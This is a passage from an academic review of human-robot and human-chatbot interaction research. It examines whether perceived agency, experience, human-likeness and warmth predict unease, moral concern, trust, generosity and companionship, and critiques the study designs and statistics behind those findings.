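In that experiment, 45 people read about a supercomputer. One version described it as an ordinary but powerful computer, another said it could plan and control itself, and a third said it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions. In a third experiment, 44 people saw a picture of a man and read that he was normal, unable to plan, or unable to feel. The table shows how uneasy participants felt in all three experiments, on a scale from 1 to 5:

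| Target | Unease |
|---|---|
| Kaspar, seen from behind | 1.32 |
| Kaspar, with its face visible | 1.77 |
| Ordinary supercomputer | 1.22 |
| Supercomputer that can plan | 1.36 |
| Supercomputer that can feel | 3.27 |
| Normal man | 1.88 |
| Man who cannot plan | 1.98 |
| Man who cannot feel | 2.88 |

The supercomputer had no human-like features, so its appearance can't explain why people were unsettled by the version that could feel. The man looked the same in every version, and people found him more unsettling when he had less experience, or capacity to feel. Gray and Wegner conclude that people are uneasy when experience appears where they don't expect it or is missing where they expect it.

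Evidence for the expectation itself is weaker. Gray and Wegner asked another 28 people how well experience words such as "hunger" and agency words such as "self-control" describe typical humans and computers. Humans scored much higher on both, but the gap was no larger for experience than for agency. Gray and Wegner suggest that people's deeper expectations differ from the answers they give when asked directly. This is possible, but then the main evidence for these expectations is the unease they are supposed to explain.

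Later studies of written descriptions support Gray and Wegner. In four online experiments by Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020), robots described as able to feel seemed eerier than those described as able to plan, and robots described as mere tools seemed least eerie. But according to Jang and colleagues, MacDorman combined earlier studies in a 2024 analysis and found that appearance often affected eeriness more than perceived experience did. When people could see the robot as well as read about it, describing it as able to feel had a negligible effect. Perceived experience can therefore make a machine unsettling even if it doesn't look human, but it probably isn't the main reason a strange-looking robot is unsettling.

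Human-likeness and perceived mind can also vary independently. Jang and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Stein and Ohler in which people met empathic characters in virtual reality. The characters seemed eerier to people who believed an AI controlled them than to people who believed a human did, although both groups found them equally human-like.

### A counselor that talks about its feelings

Jang and colleagues varied external and internal human-likeness in the same experiment. They had 193 Korean university students chat with "Cure", an AI counselor with prewritten messages, about topics such as academic stress. Cure's picture was either a faceless robotic device or a photograph of a woman. In one version of the conversation, Cure described problems such as high expectations as general facts. In another, it described how students it had counseled felt about these problems. In a third,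 it claimed to have such feelings itself ("I have also felt held back by high expectations").

Afterward, participants rated how close they felt to Cure (intimacy), how far they trusted its ability as a counselor, and how human-like it seemed, all from 1 to 7:

| Picture | What Cure described | Intimacy | Trust | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic device | Facts | 3.25 | 4.12 | 3.13 |
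| Robotic device | Students' feelings | 4.21 | 4.37 | 4.24 |
| Robotic device | Its own feelings | 3.45 | 3.60 | 3.26 |
| Woman | Facts | 2.90 | 3.19 | 2.65 |
| Woman | Students' feelings | 3.35 | 3.83 | 3.28 |
| Woman | Its own feelings | 4.11 | 4.26 | 3.34 |

When Cure had a woman's picture, intimacy and trust were highest if it claimed its own feelings, but when it looked like a machine, they were highest if it described other people's feelings. The differences in trust between the three machine-like versions were not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants did not find any version of the conversation more inappropriate than another, so oversharing alone does not seem to explain the lower ratings when the machine-like Cure claimed feelings.

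People rated Cure as less human-like when it had a photograph of a real woman (3.09 against 3.54). The rating combined five pairs of opposites, including "fake" and "natural", "machine-like" and "human-like", and "unconscious" and "conscious". A chatbot with a stock photograph may seem fake. The questionnaire, a standard one for human-likeness, measures more than how human something looks.

The experiment also hints that people judge human-likeness separately from experience. In an additional study, 41 adults read all three kinds of message and rated Cure's capacity for experience at 3.24 when it stated facts, 3.78 when it described students' feelings and 4.34 when it claimed feelings of its own. In the main experiment, however, the machine-like Cure seemed less human-like when it claimed feelings than when it described those of students. Because different people gave the two kinds of rating,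 and the main experiment measured perceived agency and experience only before the conversation, the results can't show whether perceived experience rose while human-likeness fell in the same people.

Other features of the study also call for caution. The second and third versions of the conversation differed in whose feelings Cure described as well as in how much feeling it expressed. The researchers also excluded 21 participants, all from the group in which a machine-like Cure described students' feelings, because many responses had arrived within a short time and those participants differed from the rest. The exclusion may have been justified, but the peak comes from the high ratings of the 31 people who remained in that group. The effects also became smaller when the researchers adjusted for how much mind participants saw in AI counselors beforehand, which suggests that the groups differed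 before they met Cure.

### Companion chatbots and social benefit

In *Chatbots as Social Companions*, Guingrich and Graziano (2023) measured human-likeness, consciousness, experience and agency separately. They surveyed 82 regular users of the companion chatbot Replika, recruited through an online forum, and 135 people in the US and UK who did not use companion chatbots. Users rated how harmful or helpful their relationship with the chatbot had been for their social interactions, relationships with family and friends, and self-esteem. Non-users read about Replika and imagined having such a relationship.

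The researchers averaged these three answers into a score for social benefit. The last two columns show how strongly each perception correlated with it:

| Perception of the chatbot | Users' average (1 to 7) | Non-users' average (1 to 7) | Correlation, users | Correlation, non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 4.33 | 2.99 | .52 | .50 |
| Consciousness | 4.00 | 3.01 | .44 | .28 |
| Experience | 3.60 | 1.96 | .43 | .33 |
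| Agency | 3.61 | 3.91 | .32 | .32 |

Human-likeness was the measure most closely related to social benefit in both groups. Among users, all four perceptions together explained 26% of the variation in benefit, and human-likeness alone explained as much. Removing human-likeness from the four lowered the figure to 17%, while removing any one of the others made almost no difference.

The case for a third dimension needs results like this one, but Guingrich and Graziano offer two explanations that don't require another dimension. Human-likeness may be a broad category that includes consciousness, experience and agency, each of which captures only part of it. People may also find human-likeness easier to rate than hidden qualities such as consciousness, so its ratings may contain less noise.

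The users' correlations are also imprecise. Judging by the reported statistics, the correlation for human-likeness included only about 60 of the 82 users. With a sample of that size, a correlation of .52 is compatible with a true value from about .3 to .7, a range that includes the correlations for the other three perceptions. But non-users showed a similar pattern, which makes the result more convincing.

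Self-report is a more serious limitation. The study measured whether people believed that Replika had helped or would help their friendships, not whether those friendships improved. People who are fond of a chatbot may describe it as both human-like and good for them, which would produce a correlation even if neither belief affected the other. Users who had bad experiences were also less likely to be on a forum for Replika users. Guingrich and Graziano add that lonely people may be more motivated to see a chatbot as human and may gain more from its company.

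The survey results also only partly fit Gray and Wegner's claim that machines with feelings are unsettling. When asked how comfortable they would be if the chatbot really had emotions, users averaged 5.46 out of 7 and non-users 3.05. Either familiarity reduces the unease, or people who feel it don't become regular users.

### A questionnaire with a factor for animacy

Spatola, Kühnlenz and Cheng, in *Perception and evaluation in human-robot interaction*, developed a questionnaire in which "human-like" belongs to a factor of its own. They showed each of 360 people a picture of one of 20 robots and asked how well 37 adjectives described it. They then kept the four most central adjectives from each of four factors. The resulting questionnaire is called the Human-Robot Interaction Evaluation Scale:

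| Factor | Adjectives |
|---|---|
| Sociability | Warm, likeable, trustworthy, friendly |
| Agency | Self-reliant, rational, intentional, intelligent |
| Animacy | Human-like, alive, natural, real |
| Disturbance | Creepy, scary, uncanny, weird |

"Human-like" had a loading of .65 on animacy, .15 on agency and .03 on sociability. The four factors together accounted for 71.8% of the variation, but animacy accounted for the least, at 6.7%.

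Takahashi and colleagues used much more varied targets and found that "human-like" grouped with "warm" instead. Some robots look much more human than others without seeming much warmer, so the two adjectives can separate more easily when all the targets are robots.

The animacy factor is weak evidence for a third dimension of perceived mind, because being real, natural or alive is not a mental capacity; a tree is all three. The questionnaire also can't show whether animacy differs from experience, because none of its 16 adjectives is about feeling. The original list included "emotional", which grouped with "warm" and "friendly", but the final version does not.

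Spatola and colleagues confirmed the four factors in three further studies. In one, 1,086 people rated five robots that ranged from low to high in human-likeness according to an existing database. Ratings of animacy followed the database's order, and the more human-shaped robots also tended to score higher on agency. People who saw more animacy in the robots generally saw more agency and sociability too, a pattern that disturbance did not follow. The researchers therefore suggested that animacy, agency and sociability all reflect a general tendency to anthropomorphize.

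In the last study, 81 students met a one-meter humanoid robot. About half only looked at it, while the others talked with it as a hidden person controlled its side of the conversation. The robot's body and movements were identical for both groups, yet the students who talked with it rated it higher on animacy, agency and sociability. Conversation can therefore make a robot seem more human-like without changing its appearance, but it also makes the robot seem to have more of a mind.

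### A chatbot with more mind than a robot

People probably sometimes see more mind in a chatbot without a body than in a humanoid robot, which should not happen if they judge minds mainly by how human a body looks. In Stone's survey, people rated ChatGPT above robots on thinking and no lower than robots on experience. The contrast was larger in Gray and Wegner's experiments. On the same two questions about pain and fear, people gave the supercomputer an average of 4.53 out of 5 and Kaspar, with its face visible, 1.71. However, these were separate experiments, and the participants had been told that the supercomputer could feel.

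"More mind" can also mean either higher ratings of a robot's mental capacities or a greater tendency to say outright that it has a mind. Koban and Banks, who analyzed six studies of a humanoid robot with 967 participants in total, draw this distinction. Someone might rate a chatbot highly on reasoning and memory but still say it has no mind.

A defender of the cue explanation could reasonably reply that fluent language is also a human-like cue, and a more informative one than a face. But if anything that suggests a mind counts as human-like, it is true by definition that human-likeness makes people perceive minds. The explanation remains testable only if researchers specify which resemblance they mean, such as a face, a voice or claims about feelings.

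People may also imagine a body for a chatbot that doesn't have one. Jang and colleagues cite Nowak and Biocca's proposal that people picture an unseen partner as human by default. But in Nowak and Biocca's 2003 study, people had a stronger sense of being with someone when they saw a less human-like image than when they saw a very human-like image or no image, so a chatbot without a picture may not benefit from this default.

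The chatbot and the robot also raise a problem for treating human-likeness as a dimension of mind. Suppose people see more mind in the chatbot and say which of the two is more human-like. Those who choose the robot are judging its body, while those who choose the chatbot may just be restating how much agency and experience they see in it.

One solution is to separate how much a mind can do and feel from how closely it resembles a human mind. An octopus might seem able to plan and suffer but still seem to have a mind quite unlike a person's. If one chatbot claimed to enjoy a friend's company and another claimed to enjoy long prime numbers, people could attribute equally strong feelings to both and still find the first more human-like. Human-likeness in this sense would be about the mind and would not obviously reduce to agency and experience, but none of these studies tested it.

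### Applying the tests to human-likeness

Resemblance to humans in looks or voice affects how much mind people perceive, but it is not itself a perception of mind. Perceiving a humanlike inner life does count as perceiving a mind, but the case that it is more than agency and experience is incomplete. Guingrich and Graziano measured all three and found that human-likeness helped predict social benefit beyond what agency and experience predicted, but they did not test whether the individual questions formed separate factors. Spatola and colleagues did find a separate factor for human-likeness, but they did not measure experience.

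The evidence from replication is also partial. Animacy reappeared with new robots and new participants, but the same team ran all four studies, and none included a chatbot. A human-likeness factor found among robots may depend on differences in body shape, which text chatbots don't have.

Human-likeness has stronger predictive evidence than most of the other candidates for a third dimension, since it was linked with social benefit among both users and non-users. In a stronger test, researchers would present the same conversation as text, in a human voice or through a humanoid robot, and measure perceived agency, experience and human-likeness. They could then check whether human-likeness helps predict something people do, such as returning for another conversation a week later.

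## What each dimension predicts about how people treat AI

If the agency and experience people perceive in a chatbot already predict how they will treat it, also measuring how warm, honest or human-like it seems to them may not improve the prediction. Psychologists call any such improvement *incremental prediction*.

### When a new rating improves a forecast

Perceived honesty can correlate with trust without improving predictions of trust that already use perceived agency. Suppose agency correlates .5 with how much people trust a set of chatbots, and honesty correlates .8 with agency. Honesty would then correlate .4 with trust (.5 × .8) even if it had no other connection to trust. A regression that includes both ratings would give honesty a weight of zero, because among chatbots with the same agency rating, those rated more honest would get no more trust.

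Noise in the ratings can also make this regression misleading. Suppose an agency rating has a reliability of .7, meaning that 70% of its variation reflects real differences and the rest is noise. Suppose the honesty rating is only a second measure of agency, with the same reliability, and true agency correlates .5 with trust. The agency rating alone would explain 17.5% of the variation in trust, and adding the honesty rating would raise this to 20.6%. That increase would be statistically significant about half the time with 100 people and almost always with 1,000, even though the honesty rating measures nothing new.

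In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) used simulations to show how common this error can be. False positives were most frequent in large samples with moderately reliable measures, and their rate sometimes approached 100%. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend using structural equation models to account for the measurement error.

### Blame and moral concern

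The 2007 survey linked agency to punishment and experience to protection from harm, but it included only one robot. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* reports ratings from 975 US adults, who each rated 13 of 26 entities from 0 to 100. Fourteen of the entities were AI systems, including ChatGPT, a Roomba vacuum cleaner, a self-driving Tesla, a robot puppy called Jennie, and Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy.

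The study measured moral agency by asking participants to rate how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. It measured moral patiency by asking them to rate how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserved.

| Rating | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Jennie, 22 | Cicero, 39 | 94 |
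| Experience | Roomba, 5 | Jennie, 17 | 97 |
| Moral agency | Roomba, 23 | Tesla, 55 | 94 |
| Moral patiency | Roomba, 18 | Jennie, 36 | 95 |

People saw about as much experience in ChatGPT as in a rock. They saw about as much moral agency in the Tesla as in a chimpanzee, but less moral patiency in every AI than in an ant.

The researchers then predicted each moral rating of the AIs from agency and experience together. The middle columns show how many points higher the moral rating was when agency or experience was 10 points higher and the other stayed the same:

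| Moral rating of AIs | 10 points more agency | 10 points more experience | Variation explained by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral agency | 2.8 | 2.6 | 11% |
| Moral patiency | 2.0 | 4.3 | 18% |

For AIs, each dimension therefore adds predictive information beyond the other, and each helps predict more than one kind of moral judgment. For the entities that were not AIs, experience had almost no link to moral agency once the model included agency, which is closer to the 2007 pattern. But the size of the link for AIs is uncertain. When the researchers analyzed all 26 entities together, an AI rated 10 points higher on experience tended to be rated only about one point higher on moral agency.

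The Corion experiments by Pauketat and colleagues also linked agency to moral concern. In the first, the autonomous description raised agreement that AIs deserve respect and protection by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. In the second, the sentient description raised it by about 0.3 points, which was not quite statistically significant. The questions were about AIs in general, so the descriptions may have had a larger effect on concern for Corion itself.

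Perceived agency and experience explained less than 20% of the variation in moral ratings of AIs. Some of the rest must be noise, since each quality was measured with only two questions, and some may be unrelated to perceived minds. People rated Cicero highest in agency among the AIs, but rated only Roomba and the chess program AlphaZero lower in moral agency. The researchers suggest that people hold the Tesla more responsible because it could kill someone. They also note that the four AIs with the highest moral patiency all had physical bodies.

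Cicero and AlphaZero both got low moral ratings, which the low stakes of a board game could explain. Perceived dishonesty might also have lowered Cicero's ratings, because its description mentioned "deceptive strategies", but AlphaZero's description did not mention deception. The study did not measure perceived honesty, warmth or human-likeness, so it can't show whether any of them would explain some of the unexplained variation.

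### Cooperative machines and human-like bodies

Some evidence on warmth and human-likeness comes from a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between descriptions that vary in many features at once. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) showed each of 1,163 people 13 pairs of imaginary AIs and asked which AI in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm. Each description gave seven of 11 features, with the level of each feature chosen at random.

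The table shows how much each feature raised an AI's chance of being chosen, compared with not having it at all:

| Feature, present to a great extent | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognizes emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Has a human-like body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
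| Acts autonomously | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | 9.1 |

Because the levels were random, cooperative AIs were no more likely than others to express emotions or act autonomously, so those features don't explain the effect of cooperation. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as threatening and so feel the most moral concern for those with good intentions. If that is right, warmth could predict moral concern beyond what agency and experience predict.

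But the researchers described the AIs' behavior rather than their feelings, because some people think an AI can't have feelings at all. They also did not measure how much agency or experience participants perceived in the AIs. Participants may have assumed that a cooperative AI cares about people, and that an AI with a human-like body can feel pain. If so, warmth and human-likeness would affect moral concern through perceived experience. Ladak and colleagues think this is less likely for a human-like body, because the descriptions also included features such as emotion expression and damage avoidance. Even so, an AI that expresses emotions can seem more capable of pain if it also has skin.

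Moral judgment had the largest effect and is the closest this experiment comes to testing integrity. However, "behaves on the basis of moral judgments" could mean that an AI can tell right from wrong or that it does what is right. The result gives some support for dividing agency, because raising moral judgment from "somewhat" to "to a great extent" added 12.4 percentage points, while the same change added 8.4 for intelligence and 4.4 for autonomy.

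Warmth may also affect how people feel about taking advantage of a machine. In the Coins game run by McKee and colleagues, some participants wrote that they felt guilty about taking coins from the prosocial agents, one of which seemed "too nice". The researchers did not ask whether participants thought the agents had feelings.

### Generosity and trust in money games

*Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* (Oudah, Makovi and colleagues, 2024) used two standard games from economics. In the dictator game, a player receives money and decides how much to give to a partner, who has no say, so giving is a sign of generosity. In the trust game, the amount a player sends to a partner triples, and the partner decides how much to return. Sending money is a sign of trust because the player gains only if the partner returns more than was sent.

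In one study, 730 people played both games with bots represented by six images, ranging from very machine-like to very human-like. Perceived experience explained 91% of the differences between the images in the average amount people gave. Perceived agency explained 65% of the differences in the average amount they sent in the trust game.

These percentages describe six averages, so they don't show how well perceived mind predicts what any one person will do. They also can't separate perceived experience from human-likeness. Across the six images, perceived experience correlated .99 with other participants' ratings of human-likeness, so human-likeness would have predicted generosity almost equally well. Similarly, perceived agency correlated .90 with how pleasant the images were, so people may have trusted some bots more because they were nicer to look at.

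To address this problem, Oudah and colleagues ran another experiment with 150 new participants. A text said whether the robot could feel pain and whether it could plan actions and exercise self-control. Each of the four combinations appeared with two images, one near the machine-like end of the range and one near the human-like end. People gave more to robots described as able to feel pain, whether or not the robots could plan. They sent more in the trust game to robots described as able to plan and control themselves, whether or not the robots could feel. This is good evidence that the two dimensions affect different behavior.

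Once participants had read the text, which image they saw made no reliable difference in either game. This is evidence against the idea that a human-like appearance adds anything to what the two dimensions predict, although an experiment with 150 people could easily miss a small effect. The result also suggests that people may judge a machine by its body when they don't know whether it has feelings. That could explain why a human-like body mattered in the conjoint experiment, where the descriptions didn't mention whether an AI could feel.

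Integrity seems likely to matter in the trust game, because a robot that can plan and control itself could either return a fair share or keep everything. Participants may have taken "self-control" to mean that the robot would resist keeping everything. Oudah and colleagues did not measure how honest or fair the robots seemed, so it is unclear whether people trusted the robots' abilities or their character.

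### Taking ChatGPT's advice

Agency also predicted trust in a chatbot's advice. The 410 people who rated ChatGPT's mental states for Colombatto and colleagues also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time. When it contradicted their first answer, people switched 58% of the time.

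Colombatto and colleagues used perceived intelligence, which is close to agency, and perceived experience together to predict how often people switched. Among people who saw almost no experience in ChatGPT, those who rated its intelligence 10 points higher out of 100 switched about three percentage points more often. People who saw more experience in ChatGPT switched slightly less often. The researchers suggest that an AI with emotions may seem biased or unpredictable as a source of facts, and that the pattern could differ for advice about relationships or mental health.

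People's stated trust did not always match their behavior. Those who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of .25), but if anything they took its advice less often (-.10). So if people in a study say they trust a warm chatbot more, that doesn't show they would follow its advice.

Neither the money games nor the quiz tested whether warmth or integrity improves predictions of trust. Warmth and integrity were also unlikely to matter much in the quiz, because ChatGPT would have no reason to lie about the population of Colombia. Honesty would probably matter more if a bank's chatbot recommended the bank's own insurance.

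### Machines compared with human partners

If agency were the main basis of trust, people should trust machines less than humans. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, combined 146 studies in which people dealt with either a human or an artificial partner that performed equally well. The table gives the average difference in standard deviations, and a negative number means a lower score for the artificial partner:

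| Response to the partner | Difference | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Agency attributed to it | -0.71 | Yes |
| Prosocial behavior towards it | -0.65 | Yes |
| Responsibility attributed to it | -0.51 | Yes |
| Perceived competence | -0.46 | Yes |
| Moral engagement, such as feeling guilt | -0.38 | Yes |
| Perceived likeability | -0.35 | Yes |
| Stated trust | -0.11 | No |
| Trusting behavior | -0.02 | No |
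| Disclosing personal information | 0.03 | No |

A difference of -0.65 means about three quarters of people with a human partner behave more prosocially than the average person with an artificial one. People are therefore much less inclined to show moral or prosocial concern for machines than to rely on them or confide in them.

The lower generosity fits the finding that people see little experience in machines. The results for trust are harder to reconcile with the money games, because people saw much less agency in artificial partners but behaved as if they trusted them as much as human partners. One explanation is that participants judged their partners by performance, which the researchers had required to be equal. Oudah and colleagues mention another, that people mind betrayal by a machine less than betrayal by a person. The figures for agency and trust also come largely from different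 studies.

Human and artificial partners differed in likeability, which includes warmth, by 0.54 standard deviations when they looked different but by only 0.06 when they looked alike. Zhou and colleagues compared average responses to humans and machines, so their analysis can't show whether people are more generous to machines they find warmer, or whether warmth and perceived experience together would predict generosity better than perceived experience alone.

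### Saying that a robot has a mind

Someone may treat a robot differently once they believe outright that it has a mind. In *It feels, therefore it is*, Koban and Banks (2023) tested which perceived capacities go with that belief. Across six studies, 967 people watched or met the robot Ray, rated it on 20 capacities from Malle's three groups, and answered yes or no when asked whether it had a mind. About 53% said yes.

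The researchers entered all three groups of capacities into the same regression, so each result shows what a group adds to the other two. An odds ratio above 1 means that people with higher ratings were more likely to say yes. The last column applies each ratio to someone who would otherwise have a 50% chance of saying yes:

| Capacity, rated one point higher out of seven | Odds ratio | Chance of saying yes |
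|---|---|---|
| Feeling (affect) | 1.76 | 64% |
| Perceiving, moving and communicating (reality interaction) | 1.40 | 58% |
| Moral and social reasoning | 1.08 | 52% |

Moral and social reasoning was not a statistically significant predictor in any of the six studies or in the combined analysis. Reality interaction was significant only in the largest study and in the combined analysis. Dividing agency into these two parts might therefore improve the prediction, since only one seems to matter, but the difference between their results (1.40 and 1.08) is small enough that it could be due to chance.

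The direction of the link is also uncertain. People may decide that Ray has a mind because it seems to have feelings, or they may first decide that it has a mind and then rate its feelings higher to be consistent. Koban and Banks did not include ratings of warmth, honesty or human-likeness in the analysis.

### Companionship

The evidence that agency and experience separately predict companionship is weaker than it first appears. Banks and Li linked agency to an inspiring exchange with the chatbot Jackie, and experience to feeling in sync with it. But they ran the regressions in reverse, using the two kinds of companionship to predict how much agency, and then how much experience, people had seen in AI beforehand. The results show which kind of companionship goes with each dimension, but not whether agency improves a prediction already based on experience. The analysis included only 38 people,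 and their ratings of the two kinds of companionship correlated at .78.

In an experiment within the study, half of the 46 participants read before the conversation that Jackie had a "deep mind and emotion", and the other half read that it had neither. The first description made people see more potential for feeling in sync with Jackie, but not for an inspiring exchange. Afterward, 12 of the 23 people in that group chose a description of Jackie as a warm, empathetic entity, compared with 6 of the 23 in the other group. But the first group had also read that Jackie had "a warm personality", so the effect could come from warmth, perceived mind or both.

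Human-likeness has the best evidence of adding predictive value. It improved the prediction of social benefit among Replika users, though perhaps only because its ratings were less noisy.

The nearest evidence for warmth again comes from the Coins game, where each additional point of warmth on a five-point scale roughly doubled the odds that someone would choose to play the next round with the agent instead of alone. But wanting to play another minute of a game is very different from wanting a companion. None of these studies tests whether warmth helps predict companionship beyond what agency and experience already predict, or whether perceived honesty affects how much people want a chatbot's company.
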